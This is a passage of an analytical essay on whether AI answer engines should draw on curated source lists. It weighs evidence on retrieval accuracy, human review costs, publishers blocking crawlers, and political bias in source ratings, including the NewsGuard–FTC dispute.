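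Curated lists serve small languages worse, partly because Media Bias/Fact Check concentrates on English-language sources. But the open web has a similar weakness. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reporting in six languages. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89–91% in the others. When the chatbots answered in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, so search tools can serve even a large language poorly. Over 70% of all errors came from failures to find the right source, which suggests that a list of good Hindi outlets might improve on an unrestricted search.

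In the same test, turning off web search removed access to recent material and lowered accuracy from 89–97% to 51–61%. Guessing would have scored 20%. A closed corpus would lack recent material in much the same way until someone added the day's news. A list of approved sites avoids this delay because new articles on those sites qualify as soon as they appear, but nobody has vetted the individual articles.

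Age doesn't explain every gap, however. The Icelandic archive on the EU left about half of all questions unanswered, and 55% of those about historical context. Some of that history may be more recent than the archive, but the archive probably had gaps in older history too.

### Can a smaller collection match web search?

*Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models answer better when they can search a larger collection. The researchers built a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens (word fragments) and let models search random samples of different sizes. On two sets of factual questions, accuracy kept rising as the samples grew. A 7-billion-parameter model that could search fewer than 100 billion tokens beat a 13-billion-parameter version that couldn't search.

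On medical exam questions, a larger collection helped mainly the weakest model. Shao and colleagues suspect that these questions required more reasoning and that the collection contained too little medical literature.

In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) used software filters to cut a web crawl from 894 billion words to 172 billion, then added books, educational texts, academic papers, Wikipedia, computer code and forum posts. The resulting collection, CompactDS, has 380 billion words. They compared it with Google Search on difficult exam questions, using a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a stronger one, QwQ 32B.

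| Documents available | Llama 3.1 8B, average over five exam sets | QwQ 32B, graduate-level science | QwQ 32B, competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 58.1% | 91.0% |
| Google Search | 51.3% | 63.1% | 94.0% |
| CompactDS | 55.1% | 63.1% | 93.2% |

The filtered collection clearly beat Google with the small model and roughly tied with it with the stronger one. Google was at a disadvantage because many of the pages it found failed to load or blocked the researchers' software. To keep out leaked exam questions, the researchers also deleted any web paragraph that shared 13 consecutive words with the question, a stricter rule than they applied to CompactDS. The deletions don't explain the whole gap, since Google scored 46.4% on MMLU Pro, one of the five exam sets, even before them, against 53.1% for CompactDS.

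So a smaller, filtered collection can match web search on exam questions, whose answers rarely change. This result gives limited support to source lists. CompactDS has 639 million documents and about 180 times as many words as the copy of Wikipedia that Lewis and colleagues used in 2020. Software did most of the filtering, partly by scoring pages for educational value, and nobody checked whether the pages were accurate.

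Variety also mattered. When the small model read three passages per question, Wikipedia alone raised its average score from 48.3% to 49.4%, while the whole collection raised it to 52.2%. Removing the four sources that seemed least useful, including Reddit, made results worse. These experiments support removing junk, but not restricting a general-purpose system to a few excellent sites.

### Vetted pages change, move and vanish

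The Pew Research Center (2024), in *When Online Content Disappears*, found that 38% of a sample of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible in October 2023. Pages seem to disappear fastest when they are new, since 8% of the pages from 2023 were already gone, while the loss among the 2013 pages averages just under 5% a year.

Whole sites last longer. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) tried to visit 4,079 sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated. They found that 2% of the 3,369 reputable sites and 5% of the 710 misinformation sites no longer worked. Another 18 sites, including some whose domains were for sale, had shut down but still responded normally. An automatic link checker would pass these sites, leaving their listings open to the kind of takeover that DMOZ's listings suffered.

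A page can also go out of date without changing, and a link checker can't detect that. Somebody who knows the subject has to reread it. For a small collection this needn't be expensive. The Icelandic archive has 742 articles, and Einarsson and colleagues paid reviewers 1,500 Icelandic krónur, about EUR 10.45, per AI answer. If rereading an article cost the same, checking the whole archive would cost about EUR 7,800. Rewriting the outdated articles would cost more, but the archive went out of date mainly because the service was inactive for a decade, not because a university couldn't afford the upkeep.

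### What human review costs

Reviewing AI answers costs far more, because each new answer needs its own review. At EUR 10.45 per review, a service that gives a million answers a day would pay about EUR 10 million a day, or EUR 3.8 billion a year. Many subjects would cost more to review, because the Icelandic reviewers were students and a hospital, for example, would need doctors.

One review per answer may also be too few. When two Icelandic reviewers read the same answer, they often disagreed about whether it was publishable. Their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

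The service could instead review 1,000 randomly chosen answers a day for about EUR 10,000. If a tenth of all answers had a serious fault, the estimate from the sample would usually be within two percentage points of the true rate. That is good value for measuring quality, but users would receive the other 999,000 answers unchecked.

Rating sources avoids repeated work because many answers use the same ones. The Icelandic web answers that people reviewed contained 1,088 citations to only 442 different pages, so checking each page once would take 59% fewer checks than checking every citation. Rating whole sites saves more work. Suppose that rating a site properly takes 100 times as much work as reviewing an answer, and that each rating lasts a year.

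| What people review | Total cost | Cost per answer, at a million answers a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer | EUR 10.45 million a day | EUR 10.45 |
| 1,000 answers a day | EUR 10,450 a day | EUR 0.01 |
| 8,082 sites a year | EUR 8.4 million a year | EUR 0.02 |

On these assumptions, a year of site ratings costs less than one day of reviewing every answer.

The savings come from treating a site's pages as equally good, and often they aren't. Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news portal, also publishes opinion pieces by members of the public. Reviewers flagged its pages eight times, and every page they called untrustworthy was one of these pieces. A single rating for Vísir would either admit readers' opinions as news or exclude the news. Vísir keeps the two in separate sections, so a domain filter that accepts sections could separate them if their web addresses differ, but many sites don't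 divide their content as clearly.

Site ratings would still have been informative. Reviewers flagged 10% of the citations to the most-cited site, a fact-checking project, compared with 27% for a broadcaster opposed to the EU and over half for one tabloid-style site. Excluding the tabloid-style site would have removed many weak pages and some that no reviewer had objected to.

### Reputable publishers block AI crawlers more often

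A source list is of little use if the system can't read the sources on it. Websites use a file called robots.txt to state which crawlers they allow. Compliance is voluntary, but the major AI crawlers whose operators promise to follow the file generally do. A site can also block requests from crawlers that identify themselves.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues measured both kinds of blocking in 2025. *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons* (Zhu, 2026) compared the robots.txt rules of high-factual and low-factual outlets in a sample of 9,611 publishers.

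| Kind of block | Reputable or high-factual sites | Misinformation or low-factual sites |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI crawler, in robots.txt (Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues) | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Any AI crawler, in robots.txt (Zhu) | 47% | 8% |
| Outright refusal of Anthropic's ClaudeBot (Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues) | 24.8% | 25.6% |

The robots.txt gap had widened quickly. In September 2023, only 23% of the reputable sites disallowed an AI crawler. Sites in both groups blocked ClaudeBot outright at about the same rate, so the groups differ mainly in their robots.txt rules, which restrict only crawlers that comply.

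These figures overstate the problem for retrieval, because many publishers refuse to let AI companies train on their work but still want to appear in AI answers. In Zhu's sample, high-factual outlets were 18 percentage points more likely to restrict training crawlers than search crawlers. The gap was 4 points for low-factual outlets.

Of the 8,082 sites Zhou and colleagues studied, 2,613 had blocked ChatGPT's search or retrieval crawlers at some point by December 2025, 2,331 had blocked Perplexity's and 484 had blocked Claude's. These counts exclude crawlers used only for training. Highly factual sites made up 55% of the sample but 85–97% of the sites that blocked each platform. As they blocked ChatGPT and Perplexity, the sites still open to those two platforms became less factual on average.

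Yet the AI platforms sent people to more factual sites than ordinary search did. On a scale from 0 for the most factual to 10 for the least, the sites people reached from AI platforms in 2025 averaged between 1.68 and 2.18, weighted by traffic, compared with 2.50 for ordinary search. The platforms seem to choose well from what remains. But these scores cover only the links people followed, and a model may have read other pages that nobody clicked on.

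Some publishers may not have deliberately chosen to block AI. Liu found that nearly two thirds of the sites that blocked Google's AI training crawler did so through a one-click setting from Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic for other sites. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) likewise traces some opt-outs to the platform an owner used to build the site. A curator who finds a good source blocked could therefore ask its owner for access.

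Blocking also affects the ready-made collections that developers download. *Infini-News* (2026) reports that the number of articles in Common Crawl's news archive fell noticeably from mid-2023, when publishers began to block crawlers. The timing doesn't prove that blocking caused the drop, but a corpus built from that archive may lack some of the outlets a curator would most want.

### Licences and paywalls

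Publishers increasingly keep their own lists of approved bots. Deck (2026) reports in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* that Dow Jones began disallowing all bots on its news sites in May 2026, except those it had chosen. *The Wall Street Journal* allows more than 60 bots, including search engines' crawlers and three bots from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with Dow Jones's parent company, News Corp. *The Atlantic* allows only bots that are licensed or bring it significant traffic. About 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers now disallow bots by default.

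The same source list can therefore produce different collections for different organizations. OpenAI can list *The Wall Street Journal* and read it. A university that copied the list would need its own agreement, or would have to ignore the newspaper's stated wishes.

Google has a stronger position because it can offer publishers search traffic. Until 2026, a site could keep its pages out of AI Overviews only by giving up some of that traffic. On 31 August, Google let all websites opt out of AI Overviews without affecting their search ranking. A week later, more than 99.5% of 14,871 sites that blocked AI crawlers still appeared as sources. Liu suggests that sites stay because a citation brings visibility and some clicks, and leaving would give their place to a competitor. The one large exception was Reuters, which AI Overviews stopped citing, though it still ranked in ordinary search.

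Google's and OpenAI's search products both use unlicensed publishers as well as licensed ones. Google pays about a hundred invited publishers when their work contributes to an AI answer, but its AI Overviews cite many thousands of other sites. An answer engine limited to paid publishers would avoid most disputes over permission. But with only a hundred publishers, it would have little material on rare questions, and its list would depend on who had agreed to a price as well as who was reliable.

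Paywalls cause a less obvious failure, because the system can open the page but read only part of it. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) required logged-in paid subscriptions so that the browsers would summarise full articles instead of truncated previews. Suppose a local newspaper gives the date of the Marrow Ferry bridge in the sixth paragraph of an article, and the preview ends after the second. The system can't read the date, even though the newspaper is on the list and the link works.

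### Can models rate the sources?

Language models could rate far more sites than people can, at a much lower price. Yang and Menczer (2025), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rate news outlets and compared the results with experts' ratings. The average rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the outlets in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated, was 0.79 between models but only 0.50 between models and experts.

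That is enough to be useful for a first sort, but not to replace the experts. Combining several models wouldn't help much either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If rank correlations behave like ordinary ones, the average rating of k models would correlate with the experts' ratings at

0.50k / √(k + 0.79k(k − 1)).

For nine models this is 0.55, and no number of similar models could raise it above 0.56.

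Larger models also declined more often to rate an outlet for lack of information, while smaller ones made more errors. Models may therefore be least helpful with obscure sites, the same ones human raters haven't reached.

Einarsson and colleagues propose that a second model read each cited page and judge it against explicit criteria before the user sees the answer. Unlike a site rating, this check could separate Vísir's news from its readers' opinions and assess a page published an hour ago. They haven't tested the idea, and it would add another step to every query. Their reviewers' 128 flags could serve as a first benchmark, though most of them record only one person's judgement.

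People couldn't check every source such a model flagged. The Icelandic system's web answers cited 5.8 sources on average, and reviewers flagged about a tenth of those sources. At that rate, a service giving a million answers a day would produce 580,000 flags. Many would be for the same pages, but people could still review only a minority, leaving the rest to the model.

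## Can a source list be neutral, and who should keep it?

A source list can apply the same published rules to every outlet, but it can't be neutral in every sense that people care about. If outlets on one side of politics publish more falsehoods, the same rules will exclude more of that side's outlets, and keeping equal numbers from each side would require different rules for each. Algorithmic ranking has the same problem. Its rankings are also harder to inspect, and they can change without anyone deciding to change them.

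Raters mostly agree about which news sites are reliable, and politically balanced panels of ordinary people give ratings close to those of professional fact-checkers. People disagree more about who should be allowed to act on such ratings. This dispute has reached the US courts, where the ratings company NewsGuard is suing the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law.

### The case against any keeper

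Whoever keeps a closed list decides in advance which outlets any answer can draw on. An editor has similar power over one newspaper, but its readers know whose choices they are reading and can buy another. People who ask an AI system about a tax bill can't see which outlets the list shut out, or what those outlets would have told them, so they don't know they have anything to complain about.

Einarsson and colleagues accept that an approved list would make a public service more reliable, but object that it concentrates editorial power in whoever maintains it. They find this uncomfortable for a public body, and they aren't sure AI companies should judge sources either.

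There is also no agreed definition of a trustworthy source. It could be one that has a record of getting facts right, corrects its errors, or is independent of the people it covers. A state newspaper may name its owner and label its advertisements but never report on a massacre, while a partisan blog may quote documents scrupulously but ignore any that hurt its side. Anyone who ranks these two has to decide how much each fault matters, and the published criteria only record that decision.

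Whether a source is suitable also depends on the question. Of the 287 questions in the Icelandic study, 83 were about people's positions in the debate over the European Union. A broadcaster that campaigns against the EU is weak evidence about EU law but good evidence about what the EU's opponents argue. A list that excludes it entirely will serve questions about the law at the expense of questions about the debate.

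Reputable outlets sometimes make the same mistake, and a list of reputable outlets then excludes the people who would have pointed it out. Sibarium (2026), in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, recalls that NewsGuard's co-founder Steven Brill suggested in 2020 that the *New York Post*'s story about Hunter Biden's laptop was a "hoax". Other newspapers later authenticated thousands of emails from the laptop. If a list's keeper had dropped the *Post* over that story, an AI system using the list would have been left with the outlets that had doubted it.

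### Ranking also selects

An AI system without a curated source list still depends on a selection of sources. If it reads only the top five search results, it excludes everything ranked lower, and a company chose the signals that determine the ranking. Introna and Nissenbaum made this point about search engines in 2000, and it applies more strongly to a model that reads five pages than to a person who can scroll.

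Outsiders can check a list more easily than a ranking, just as they could check an early directory more easily than a search engine. A critic can read a list of 1,000 sites in an afternoon, but would have to run many queries to find out what a ranking excludes.

This is a good answer to the complaint about hidden power, as long as the keeper publishes the list, but it doesn't settle what "trustworthy" means. Ranking also still has one advantage, because an unknown site with the best page on a subject can earn a place without anyone's approval.

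### The politics of the Icelandic citations

The Icelandic study shows how an unnoticed political tilt can appear and disappear. From the national survey of media use, Einarsson and colleagues calculated each outlet's audience skew: the share of its audience on the right minus the share on the left, compared with the same figure for the whole population. If 45% of an outlet's readers are on the right and 25% on the left, in an evenly divided country, its skew is +0.20. They then averaged the skew over all the system's citations of those outlets,

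average skew = Σ nᵢsᵢ / Σ nᵢ,

where sᵢ is the skew of outlet i and nᵢ is the number of times the system cited it.

The web answers prepared for the main study included 153 citations of nine outlets in the survey. These citations had an average skew of +0.17, and 57% went to outlets whose audiences lean right. The tilt disappeared in the researchers' later test of the preferred-sites list, which also unexpectedly produced citations of RÚV.

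| | Main study | Later test, with the list | Later test, without the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average skew towards the right | +0.17 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Average skew towards internationalism | About 0 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Citations of RÚV, the public broadcaster | 0 | 50 | 50 |

RÚV's absence explains only part of the tilt. If the main study's answers had also cited RÚV 50 times, and RÚV's audience were exactly as balanced as the population, the average would have fallen only to 0.17 × 153/203, or +0.13. It would have reached zero only if RÚV's audience had a skew of −0.52, which is implausible for the country's most widely used news source. The mix of other sources must have changed as well. The main study's answers drew heavily on Útvarp Saga, a station whose audience leans nationalist, while the answers in each half of the later test cited it only 10 times.

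Nobody at the university chose to start or stop favouring outlets with right-leaning audiences. The only known differences between the runs were the citation format and the dates, which were a few days apart. A developer could therefore publish an honest audit with a neutral result while the public used a version that favoured one side. An enforced list could also favour one side, but its contents would stay the same until somebody edited them.

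These figures measure who reads an outlet, not the slant of the article the system cited, and they cover only Icelandic news outlets. Including the list in the prompt made no difference to the political profile, but most of the model's citations were to sources outside the list, so the test can't show what an enforced list would do.

### Did the reviewers have opinions of their own?

The outlets that the study's reviewers most often flagged as unfit sources appear close together on the survey's map. Their audiences lean right and nationalist, and the public rates them as the least politically independent. Einarsson and colleagues treat this as independent support for the reviewers' flags.

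The position of the audiences is very weak evidence, because this cluster could come from reviewers who applied fair standards to bad outlets or from pro-EU reviewers who disliked nationalist ones. The public's ratings of independence are better evidence because they come from people other than the reviewers, though some raters may know the smaller outlets only by reputation.

The researchers acknowledge that their reviewers, who had studied European affairs, might hold views on EU membership that affected which sources they trusted. To limit this, they asked reviewers to judge the sources, not an answer's conclusion, and hid reviewers' verdicts from one another. Adding a few opponents of membership to the panel would have tested for this effect directly.

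The list of preferred sites came from the same fact-checking project as the material for the questions, which a doctoral student had built with the help of language models. Einarsson and colleagues warn that their "trusted" label may reflect that project's editorial judgements.

Even if the source list is fair and each cited source passes inspection, the answer as a whole can present only one side of an argument. The researchers therefore propose that reviewers score the answer's balance separately.

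### How far do raters agree?

Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings of news sites and found that they generally correlated highly with one another. This agreement between separate raters suggests that trustworthiness is not purely a matter of taste. The researchers also filled in missing ratings statistically and combined the sets into a single score for each of 11,520 sites.

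The score comes from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of several measurements that best captures what they have in common. It works here because the six sets largely measure the same thing, but what they share may include a prejudice. Raters who have similar training and read the same newspapers could make the same mistakes, just as websites that copy one another can outweigh a correct archive.

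High correlations between raters can also hide the disagreements that matter most to a list's keeper. If a collection includes both the BBC and sites that invent stories, raters' scores will correlate highly because every competent rater separates the two, even if they disagree about the outlets in between. Raters who rank every site in the same order can still set different cutoffs, so that one admits a third of the sites and another admits half.

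*Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (Pennycook and Rand, 2019) used ratings from ordinary Americans instead. Across two experiments, almost 2,000 participants rated their trust in 60 sites (mainstream outlets, highly partisan sites, and sites that published blatantly false stories). When Democrats' and Republicans' ratings counted equally, the combined ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of eight professional fact-checkers.

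Equal weighting matters because volunteers are rarely split evenly between left and right. If 80 raters on the left give an outlet 0.9 on average and 20 on the right give it 0.3, the average across all 100 raters is 0.78, but weighting the two groups equally gives 0.60.

Democrats and Republicans both trusted mainstream outlets more than the other two kinds of site. The difference was smaller among Republicans, mostly because they trusted mainstream outlets less than Democrats did. This is strong evidence that telling newspapers from fabricators doesn't depend on party, but weaker evidence that a panel could rank two decent newspapers, because the three kinds of site differed so much.

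The study also found that people tended to distrust sites they hadn't heard of, a weakness that would matter for AI retrieval. This distrust helped them with fake sites, which few participants knew, and the panel did much worse when the researchers dropped the ratings of people who didn't know a site. But a good local newspaper or a county archive is also unfamiliar to most people, so a crowd would probably rate it lower.

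### Unequal ratings and biased ratings

*NewsBusters*, a conservative media-criticism site, has repeatedly accused NewsGuard of favouring the left. Vazquez (2023), in *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets*, reports that it rated liberal outlets 25 points higher than right-leaning ones on average, on a scale of 100. This establishes that the ratings are unequal. Whether they are biased depends on a number that the comparison doesn't contain:

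gap in ratings = gap in quality + bias.

NewsGuard's ratings are fair if the liberal outlets in the sample deserved to score 25 points higher. If the two groups were equally good, the whole 25-point gap is bias, and if the liberal outlets deserved to score 40 points higher, NewsGuard is biased in favour of the right.

The average also depends on which outlets a critic counts. Suppose a critic counts fifteen on each side, and all of them score 80 except five fringe sites on the right, which score 10. The right's average is then 57, which is 23 points below the left's, even though ordinary conservative newspapers score the same as their liberal counterparts.

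NewsGuard's reply has a similar weakness. Its petition to the FTC cites right-leaning outlets that score higher than left-leaning ones. These examples don't rule out bias, because a company that took ten points from every conservative site could still find plenty of them.

Better evidence would have to measure quality separately from the ratings. Three tests could do this:

- Researchers could give raters the same articles with the outlets' names removed or swapped. A fair rater's scores should barely change.
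- They could match outlets from each side that have similar records of error, compiled by somebody else, and compare the ratings. The record has to be fair too, since fact-checkers choose which claims to check.
- They could ask people with opposing politics to apply the published criteria separately, then look at where they part ways.

Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) came close to the last of these in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*. They studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users around the 2020 American election and found that Trump's supporters shared far more links to low-quality news sites than Biden's did, even when only Republicans' ratings determined which sites were low-quality. So an unbiased rule can have very unequal effects. But the study measured what people shared, which a few popular sites can dominate, so it can't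 show that NewsGuard treated any given outlet fairly.

### Wikipedia's list

Wikipedia's editors keep the best-known public list of judgements about sources. It covers the sources they argue about most often and sorts them into groups that include "generally reliable", "no consensus", "generally unreliable" and "deprecated". Editors should almost never cite deprecated sources. Each entry summarises past discussions and links to them, so a reader can see who argued what.

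The list began as a way to stop repeating arguments. In 2017, for example, editors decided after a long debate that they should generally not cite the *Daily Mail*. Entries can also depend on the subject, which a single score for each outlet can't show. Editors found Fox News generally unreliable on politics and science, but generally reliable on other news.

Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who became one of its main critics, called in 2025 for it to abolish its source blacklists. He argues that they shut out conservative views, and that editors who share an outlook treat their own consensus as neutrality. Anyone may join the discussions about sources, but only the few who have the time and know the rules do, and nobody selects them to represent readers.

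Research gives the critics some support. Yang and Colavizza (2024), in *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia*, examined almost 30 million citations and found that editors moderately but systematically favoured liberal news outlets. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for the outlets' factual reliability. This kind of comparison is right for separating inequality from bias, although it relies on third-party reliability ratings. The study also measures which outlets editors cited, and the source list is only one influence on those choices.

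Defenders can point out that the record is public, that any editor can reopen a decision with new evidence, and that the community has deprecated left-wing sites such as Occupy Democrats as well as right-wing ones. They add that the list isn't meant to be complete. A source nobody has argued about doesn't appear on it, however good it is. An AI developer who allowed only the "generally reliable" entries would therefore exclude most of the world's good sources, including nearly every local archive.

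### What NewsGuard rates, and where the ratings appear

NewsGuard's journalists score news sites on nine criteria. The most heavily weighted, worth 22 of 100 points, is whether a site avoids repeatedly publishing false or egregiously misleading content. Others cover corrections, the separation of news from opinion, and disclosure of who owns the site. The company publishes its reasoning for each site along with the publisher's comments.

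Sibarium's main complaint is that NewsGuard rates *China Daily*, a Chinese state-owned newspaper, more than twice as high as Newsmax, a conservative American network. NewsGuard's scores add up points for different practices, so a score twice as high doesn't mean that a story is twice as likely to be true. An outlet can earn many of those points while avoiding every subject that its government forbids. It is therefore fair to object if an AI developer uses the score as a prior for the newspaper's reliability on Chinese politics, whatever one thinks of Newsmax.

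The ratings' influence depends on where they enter the system. On 12 May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its paid browser extension would show its ratings beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. Novaknown points out that OpenAI and Google did not build these labels into their chatbots. Because the labels appear after the model has written its answer, they can change what a reader believes but not which sources the model used.

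NewsGuard's own chatbot answers only from sources that the company rates as generally reliable. NewsGuard says that 12,000 of the more than 36,000 sources it has rated meet that standard.

Since February 2023, NewsGuard has also offered its ratings to AI companies for training models. This is the least visible use, because nobody can read the ratings back out of a model's parameters. Sibarium's article quotes NewsGuard encouraging this use, but that encouragement isn't evidence of how any particular model was trained.

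### The FTC's case and NewsGuard's

The dispute began over advertising. NewsGuard sold its ratings to advertisers who wanted to keep their ads off unreliable sites. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chairman, wrote that the company had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. The FTC's documents and the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* cover the main events since then.

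| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | The FTC demands NewsGuard's records back to 2018 |
| September 2025 | The FTC approves a merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and IPG, on conditions that NewsGuard says stop them from using its ratings |
| February 2026 | NewsGuard sues the FTC |
| March 2026 | The FTC refuses to cancel its demand |
| April 2026 | The FTC settles with three more advertising groups and drops the demand; a judge refuses NewsGuard an injunction, and it appeals |
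| October 2026 | The appeals court hears the case |

The FTC says it was investigating collusion, not opinions. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson explains that the FTC wanted to know whether advertisers and their ad agencies had agreed to use the same lists to decide where not to advertise. Competitors who jointly refuse to deal with someone may break competition law even if each could lawfully refuse alone. Ferguson concludes that the FTC hadn't singled out NewsGuard, because it was one of seventeen organisations with such demands outstanding. He adds that the company had shown no change in what it published.

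In its complaint, NewsGuard (2026) calls the antitrust investigation a pretext for punishing a news organisation. The company had handed over more than 41,000 pages, and its petition put the legal costs at over 28% of its revenue from the advertising service under investigation. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* sides with NewsGuard, arguing that Ferguson had publicly declared an intent to punish the company for its ratings. Media Matters, a liberal group that had received a similar demand, persuaded a judge to block it, according to a D.C. Circuit (2025) order in that case.

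When the FTC dropped its demand, it told the court that the new settlements had "resolved the issues related to NewsGuard". NewsGuard replied that the settlements made things worse, because more of its potential customers were now under restrictions. The judge denied NewsGuard an injunction because it hadn't shown irreparable harm, but left it free to ask again. The decision didn't settle whether the FTC had retaliated.

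The appeal judges also concentrated on harm, asking NewsGuard's lawyer what damage the investigation and the merger conditions had done, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026) quotes the lawyer, Robert Corn-Revere, telling them that the First Amendment "restrains governmental actors and protects private ones". No ruling had appeared by early December.

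The judges' ruling won't establish whether NewsGuard's ratings are fair. The First Amendment protects biased opinions too, so NewsGuard could win even if its critics are right about its scores, and it could also lose if the scores are fair.

### Official rules about neutrality

The settlements contain the most detailed official rule on source lists. The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) bars the advertising company WPP from using publisher lists or ratings based on political viewpoint or on a third party's journalistic standards. The order counts opinions about whether news reporting is true as viewpoints, with an exception for fraudulent content. It lasts ten years, and WPP admitted no wrongdoing.

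WPP may still apply such a list if an advertiser expressly asks for it, but may not offer one client's list to another. The rule therefore lets only the advertiser judge sources. The FTC says that, after a later settlement with Havas, all of the "Big Six" American advertising agencies are subject to similar orders.

The orders cover ad buying in the United States, not AI retrieval. If a similar rule applied to AI retrieval, a hospital could still set its own domain filter, but an AI company could not use NewsGuard's ratings by default. The company would also struggle to exclude a site for repeatedly publishing false stories, because judging the stories false could count as a viewpoint. Such a rule would protect outlets from biased list keepers, but it would do so by banning much of what makes a list useful.

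In July 2025, the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* directed agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Under it, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. The order doesn't mention source lists and covers only what the government buys, but a list that users can read seems more likely to satisfy it than a hidden ranking adjustment.

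### Who could keep the list?

| Keeper | Gain | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| The AI provider | Can enforce the list and correct it within hours | Can favour its business partners without anyone noticing |
| A public body | Can serve small languages and unprofitable subjects | Depends on politicians whom the sources criticise |
| An outside rater | Separates judging sources from writing answers | Needs customers, and passes each mistake on to all of them |
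| A crowd | Can include people who disagree | Marks down unfamiliar sources, and organised groups can join in bulk |
| Several competing lists | Makes disagreements visible and gives users an alternative | Multiplies the cost, and somebody still picks the default |
| The user | Imposes nobody else's judgement | Requires knowledge and effort that few users will supply |

A provider can have a conflict of interest without being dishonest. A company that already pays for a newspaper's articles gets more for its money by citing them, and it may find reasons to distrust a newspaper that is suing it. If the company publishes its source list, outsiders can at least count how many of its partners are on it.

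Public bodies have trouble appearing independent even when they are. Iceland's foreign ministry, part of the government that proposed the referendum on accession talks, funds the university's EU service. The ministry had no role in the study, but an opponent of the EU could reasonably want more than an assurance of that. Stable funding that doesn't depend on one ministry would help, and so would giving the opposition a say in choosing who keeps the list.

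An outside rater avoids that problem but has to earn revenue. NewsGuard sells ratings to some of the companies whose products it audits, and the FTC's orders show how a government can pressure a rater by restricting its customers. The more AI companies rely on one rater, the more a single bad rating hurts an outlet, and the more reason politicians have to interfere.

A crowd's results depend heavily on how people join it. An open vote favours whoever can mobilise the most supporters. A randomly chosen panel with equal numbers from each side is much harder to pack, and Pennycook and Rand's results suggest that a few hundred people could sort the obvious cases. X's Community Notes lets volunteers sign up, but generally publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. A source list could use the same rule, but many disputed outlets would then go unrated.

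Competing lists can correct one another if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each of three lists wrongly excludes a good outlet 10% of the time, and a system admits any outlet that appears on at least two of them. The outlet is left out only if two or more lists exclude it, which happens with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or about 3% of the time. If the three keepers copy one another's verdicts, the figure stays at 10%. The arrangement therefore works best with keepers who have different politics and methods, and who are the least likely to agree on a common format or share the cost.

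Letting users choose the sources responds most fully to the objection about editorial power. Einarsson and colleagues suggest letting people choose, before they ask, which sites or kinds of source an answer may draw on, and they note that few mainstream systems offer this. Some users would pick only outlets that agree with them, though they can already do that with newspapers. Most people will also keep the default setting, so the provider will still be choosing for them. And people often ask a question because they don't know the subject. Someone who wants to know when the Marrow Ferry bridge opened can't add the county archive to their list without knowing that the archive exists.
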